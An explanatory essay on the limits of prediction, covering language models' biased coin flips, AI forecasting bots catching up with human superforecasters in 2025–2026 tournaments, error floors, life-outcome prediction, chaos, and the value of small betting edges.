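Language models draw each token at random from their probabilities, but those probabilities can be far from even when a model is asked to flip a fair coin. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested six models. At temperature 1, where a model draws tokens with exactly the probabilities it gives them, Gemma, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 produced heads every time, GPT-3.5 90% of the time, GPT-4 89% and Qwen 81%. People also favour heads on the first flip, but less strongly. They started with heads 57% of the time in the Mechanical Turk experiment described earlier, and over 80% in another that the paper cites.

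When the models wrote 20 flips, they also exaggerated the human habit of switching too often between heads and tails. Eight flips of a real coin contain 3.5 switches on average, but most of the models averaged around five. This usually made their next flip easier to predict than a person's, though GPT-3.5 at high temperatures was an exception. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. It switched on 65% of flips when it wrote spaces between them, but on only 38% without them.

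Digits gave similar results. In *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance on Random Number Generation Tasks*, Harrison (2024) collected 10,000 sequences from ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT used all ten digits almost equally often, but repeated the previous digit only 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a random source and 7.6% for people in an earlier study. People counted up or down by one far more often than chance, while ChatGPT did so slightly less often than chance.

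A model may correctly describe a fair coin as landing heads half the time and still assign a 99% probability to the word "heads" when someone asks for a flip. Van Koevering and Kleinberg cite two 2025 studies of rock-paper-scissors in which models correctly described the best strategy as choosing each option a third of the time but didn't follow it. Describing the probabilities correctly doesn't help unless the model also assigns them to the tokens it is about to write.

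Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. If a model gives "heads" a 99% chance and "tails" a 1% chance at temperature 1, "heads" still has a 96% chance at temperature 1.5. At temperatures above 1.5, the models' output became too garbled for the researchers to use.

A model that predicts people should match their bias towards heads without going far beyond it. If people say heads 80% of the time, a model that gives heads a 99% probability has an average loss of 1.34 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gives heads 50%. But these chatbots had further training after they learned to predict text, so their answers don't show how well the original predictors would have done. They also all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. A model that can run code can avoid the problem by calling a random number generator.

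## How far above the best human forecasters a predictor could get

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to predict events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, although models passed people at guessing the next token years ago. Forecasting tournaments have now given that claim a first test, and by late 2026 AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. How much better they could get depends on the lowest achievable error, which no tournament measures directly.

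### AI against the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and are often about one-off events. A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates with stock prices, economic statistics, counts of violent incidents and similar data.

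The median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025 as AI systems moved ahead, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The best language model was then still 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters, after adjusting for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated the trend and projected a tie in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

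AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions, which reward looking up large amounts of data.

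The human evidence in this comparison is limited. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems answer now, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark's scoring, points out that the superforecasters' overall score gives 57 market questions the same weight as 521 dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know how the dataset questions work and can train for them. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the institute itself accepts that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

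In a more direct test, Metaculus has ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as the bots, which can't see the Pros' forecasts. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the bots' probability for what happened by the Pros' probability, and the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of that ratio. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far.

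| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, a loss of 0.29 bits per question. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.004 bits. Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

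In the spring results, according to Metaculus, the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on nine multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.5 on 21 questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples.

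In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI models took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that hobbyists also built seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament. Much of the recent progress may therefore come from the underlying language models, which everyone can use.

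The Cup is weaker evidence than the tournament against the Pros because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and a season has only about fifty questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster who scores 6.5% worse than a perfect one would win 24% of contests of that length. With hundreds of entrants, someone is bound to do well by luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI-forecasting startup Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

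### What a tie says about the ceiling

The results so far are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because AI has matched teams of trained people without clearly surpassing them. But a system that could get well beyond human level would also match people at some point as it improved.

The bot team gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. The slowdown could be the start of a plateau or just noise, since the spring score alone has a margin of error of 3.6 points. A steady lead of several points in the next few tournaments would count against the claim, and years of ties would support it.

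The ties would be harder to interpret if people improve by using the machines, because both sides could get better while staying level. Some top forecasters already use AI for research, and a forecaster at the startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional whose forecasts help him improve his own. Narayanan and Kapoor allow their human teams to use simple automated tools, but a frontier AI forecaster is much more than a simple tool.

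The tournaments also cover only some kinds of forecasting. Most of their questions resolve within a few months, and nobody has had time to check how well AI forecasts events decades away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a certain party wins. Experts there thought AI was improving at these but still behind top superforecasters.

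### Why nobody sees the floor

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, and she wins. The true chance, given everything the forecaster could have known, might have been 55% or 95%. The election won't happen again under the same conditions, so nobody can count how often she would have won. By contrast, Fudenberg and colleagues could build a table for imaginary coin flips because each history came up many times.

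We can't tell from a forecaster's calibration how much better a predictor could do. If events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, each may have had a true chance of 70%. Or 70% of them may have been certain to happen and the rest certain not to, with the forecaster unable to tell which was which. The lowest average Brier score a predictor could achieve is 0.21 in the first case and zero in the second.

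Researchers can observe a game's full range of outcomes by replaying it. The Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. If a player wins 700 of 1,000 replays from the same saved position, the best forecast is about 70%, and the floor is about 0.21. Comparing an AI's error with that floor would show how much of the error better forecasting could remove. As Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, the real world is harder to forecast than a game, so this floor wouldn't apply to elections.

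For real events, researchers have to make do with bounds and indirect evidence.

#### The best score so far

The floor can't be higher than the best expected score anyone has achieved. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the superforecasters a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The floor would then be between zero and 0.081, and the rest of the superforecasters' score would come from their own error.

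| If the floor were | The superforecasters' typical distance from the true probability would be |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3 percentage points |
| 0.07 | 10 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 18 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 25 percentage points |

Each new record lowers the upper bound on the error floor, but a record that stands for years doesn't prove that forecasters have reached it. They might all lack some skill or have missed some source of information.

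A forecaster's record can also be partly luck, and it takes many questions to tell luck from skill. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says either 40% or 60%. Their Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average. Over 99 questions, the number the Pros and bots shared in the spring, the usual random error in that difference is also about 0.01. It takes about 400 questions for the true difference to be twice the usual random error.

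#### How forecasts improve as the date nears

Forecasts usually get better as an event approaches, because new information arrives. If a forecaster uses information perfectly, today's expected Brier score equals the expected score at a later date plus the average squared change in the forecast. For example, if today's forecast is 50% and next week's will be either 80% or 20%, the expected score is 0.25 today and 0.16 next week. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 change in the forecast.

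This separates error that disappears as the event approaches from error that remains until the end. But it doesn't show that next week's news was impossible to foresee. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead. So at 300 days, much of what ordinary forecasters didn't know was already knowable. A predictor better than the superforecasters might reach the same accuracy even earlier.

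If forecasters with very different methods and data all stopped doing better than long-run frequencies at the same length of time before an event, that would suggest a real limit. Atmospheric physics explains why weather forecasting has a limit of about 15 days, but geopolitics has no comparable theory.

#### What combining forecasts adds

For two forecasts $a$ and $b$ of an event with outcome $y$, simple algebra gives

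$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-y\right)^2=\frac{(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

If two equally good forecasters typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts improves the Brier score by 0.01. Someone who knows everything both of them know must be able to do at least that well. The improvement shows that more information would help, but it doesn't show that either forecaster reasons badly, because each may already be doing as well as possible with the information they have.

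*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system did worse than the market consensus. But combining its forecasts with the consensus did better than the consensus alone, so the market's error wasn't the lowest possible with the information available to both.

When combining forecasts stops improving accuracy, the forecasters may have reached the floor, or they may all be missing the same things. In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros by itself, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they added weaker bots. Wilson reports that by the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. A simple average of good and bad forecasters can easily be worse than the good ones alone, so these declines are not evidence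 about the floor.

#### Signs that there is still room

Forecasters who keep making the same mistake haven't reached the floor of unavoidable error. According to Astral Codex Ten, both top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts reply that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so these underestimates may amount to one large error, which even a good forecaster will sometimes make.

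AI forecasters also have weaknesses that developers could fix. Telling the Future says that they can't read some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much. But they do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. One bot read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

In the other direction, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves. It describes how superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about the US Federal Reserve in response to prominent news, and turned out to be right. If AI systems get much of their accuracy from markets, they might struggle to be much more accurate than markets. Figures in *The copier line* suggest that people, at least, can beat the market. On their 57 market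 questions, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.017 lower than that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

This evidence suggests that the best forecasters haven't reached the floor, but it doesn't show how far above it they are. Astral Codex Ten similarly concluded from the sports and film data described earlier that we shouldn't expect miracles but could still see normal-sized gains.

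### Predicting how a life will turn out

Predicting a person's future differs from predicting an election because researchers can collect data on thousands of similar cases. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the children were 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the children were born. It included nearly 13,000 variables about each family, collected by the time the child was 9.

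The best predictions were poor. For school grades and material hardship (trouble paying for basics such as food and rent), the best models explained about 20% of the variation between families, which makes the typical error about 11% smaller than predicting the average for everyone. For the other four outcomes, they explained about 5%, which reduces the error by only 2.5%. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

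The teams used very different methods but tended to make their largest errors on the same families. This rules out the idea that one clever choice of algorithm would have solved the problem. The shared errors could reflect a target ceiling, but they could also come from the data, which was the same for every team. About half the families were available for training, so the teams may all have had too few families to learn from, as well as missing facts about each family.

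Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues studied this in a 2024 paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 of the families and divided the prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Irreducible error can come from things the survey didn't cover, questions that measured something badly, or events after the last survey, such as a parent's death when the child is 11. Learning error comes from having to estimate the best prediction rule from a limited number of families.

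Forty interviews can't show how much of the error is of each kind. Data on more families would reduce learning error, and recording more about each family would lower the floor on error. Lundberg and colleagues expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

National registers let researchers study far more people. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model they trained on records of about six million people in Denmark. They treated each life as a sequence of events, such as a new job, a diagnosis or a change of address, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The model predicted early deaths better than the simpler methods they compared it with, but still far from perfectly.

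Life2vec and the Fragile Families teams predicted different outcomes, so comparing the two projects doesn't show how much learning error the larger dataset removed. Registers also leave a lot out. They record that someone moved house, but usually not the argument that led to the move. A model that learned everything possible from such records could still improve with access to diaries or conversations. This is one reason a disappointing result from one dataset doesn't establish a limit on predicting people.

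### The argument from chaos

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, argues that some predictions may be impossible even for a predictor with almost perfect data. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, so a superintelligence couldn't predict the system in detail for very long.

AI Impacts has also used pinball to explain the idea. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by ten. If you know the starting position to within a millimetre, the error reaches a centimetre after one bounce. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely gives you only three more bounces. Even an initial error the size of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, reaches a centimetre after eight. In general, if errors grow by a factor of $g$ per bounce, an initial error $\delta$ reaches a size $\Delta$ after

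$$n=\frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta)}{\ln g}$$

bounces. Huge improvements in measurement therefore bring only small improvements in how far ahead you can predict. More intelligence can't help once measurement is the problem.

This is a strong argument against predicting every detail, but a weaker one against superhuman forecasting. Chaos doesn't make all outcomes equally likely. A predictor that can't predict where the ball will be after 20 bounces may still correctly predict that it leaves on the left 60% of the time. Some chaotic details also don't matter. If a party is 30 points ahead on the day before an election, rain in one town is very unlikely to change the winner.

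Someone who can keep measuring the system and intervene can also get by with short predictions. If you can track the pinball and nudge it after every bounce, you only need to predict one bounce ahead, because each new measurement replaces the accumulated error with a small one. You could also put up a rail so that you don't need to predict the bounces at all, just as a town with a high enough flood wall doesn't need to know the date of the next flood.

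Better measurement and control can therefore substitute for prediction when they are available. Someone predicting a foreign election from news reports cannot observe every voter or steer the campaign, so the argument from chaos is much more relevant to them than to someone running a factory.

### What a small edge is worth

A predictor can be superhuman without being nearly perfect, and it can be very useful even if the events are mostly random. Suppose people think that a long series of events are coin flips and will bet on either side at even odds. A better predictor picks the right side 52% of the time. It makes 10,000 independent bets of one stake each. The expected gain and its standard deviation are

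$$10{,}000\times(0.52-0.48)=400,\qquad \sqrt{10{,}000\times(1-0.04^2)}\approx 100 .$$

The expected gain of 400 stakes is four standard deviations above zero, so the predictor has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of losing money overall, even though it is wrong on 48% of the bets. A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. This predictor gives its chosen side 52%, so its expected score is 0.2496. The difference would be too small to detect in a tournament of 99 questions.

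The edge is worth much less when there are few chances to use it. After 100 bets, the expected gain is 4 stakes, with a standard deviation of about 10, and the predictor loses money about three times in ten. The chance of losing money is the same for 10,000 bets that depend on just 100 events, with 100 bets on each. Fees of 4% of each stake would eliminate the expected gain.

AI forecasters make it cheaper to use a small edge many times. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. FutureSearch's own bets on the prediction market Kalshi gained 6% between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

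Being right 52% of the time can't plausibly explain that second result. At even odds, money grows fastest in the long run when each bet is 4% of the total, and it then doubles about once every 870 bets. Going from $35 to $1.94 million takes almost 16 doublings, or around 13,600 bets. The developer presumably found much larger edges on some bets, took bigger risks, or was lucky. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people at the top of such lists usually owe some of their success to luck.
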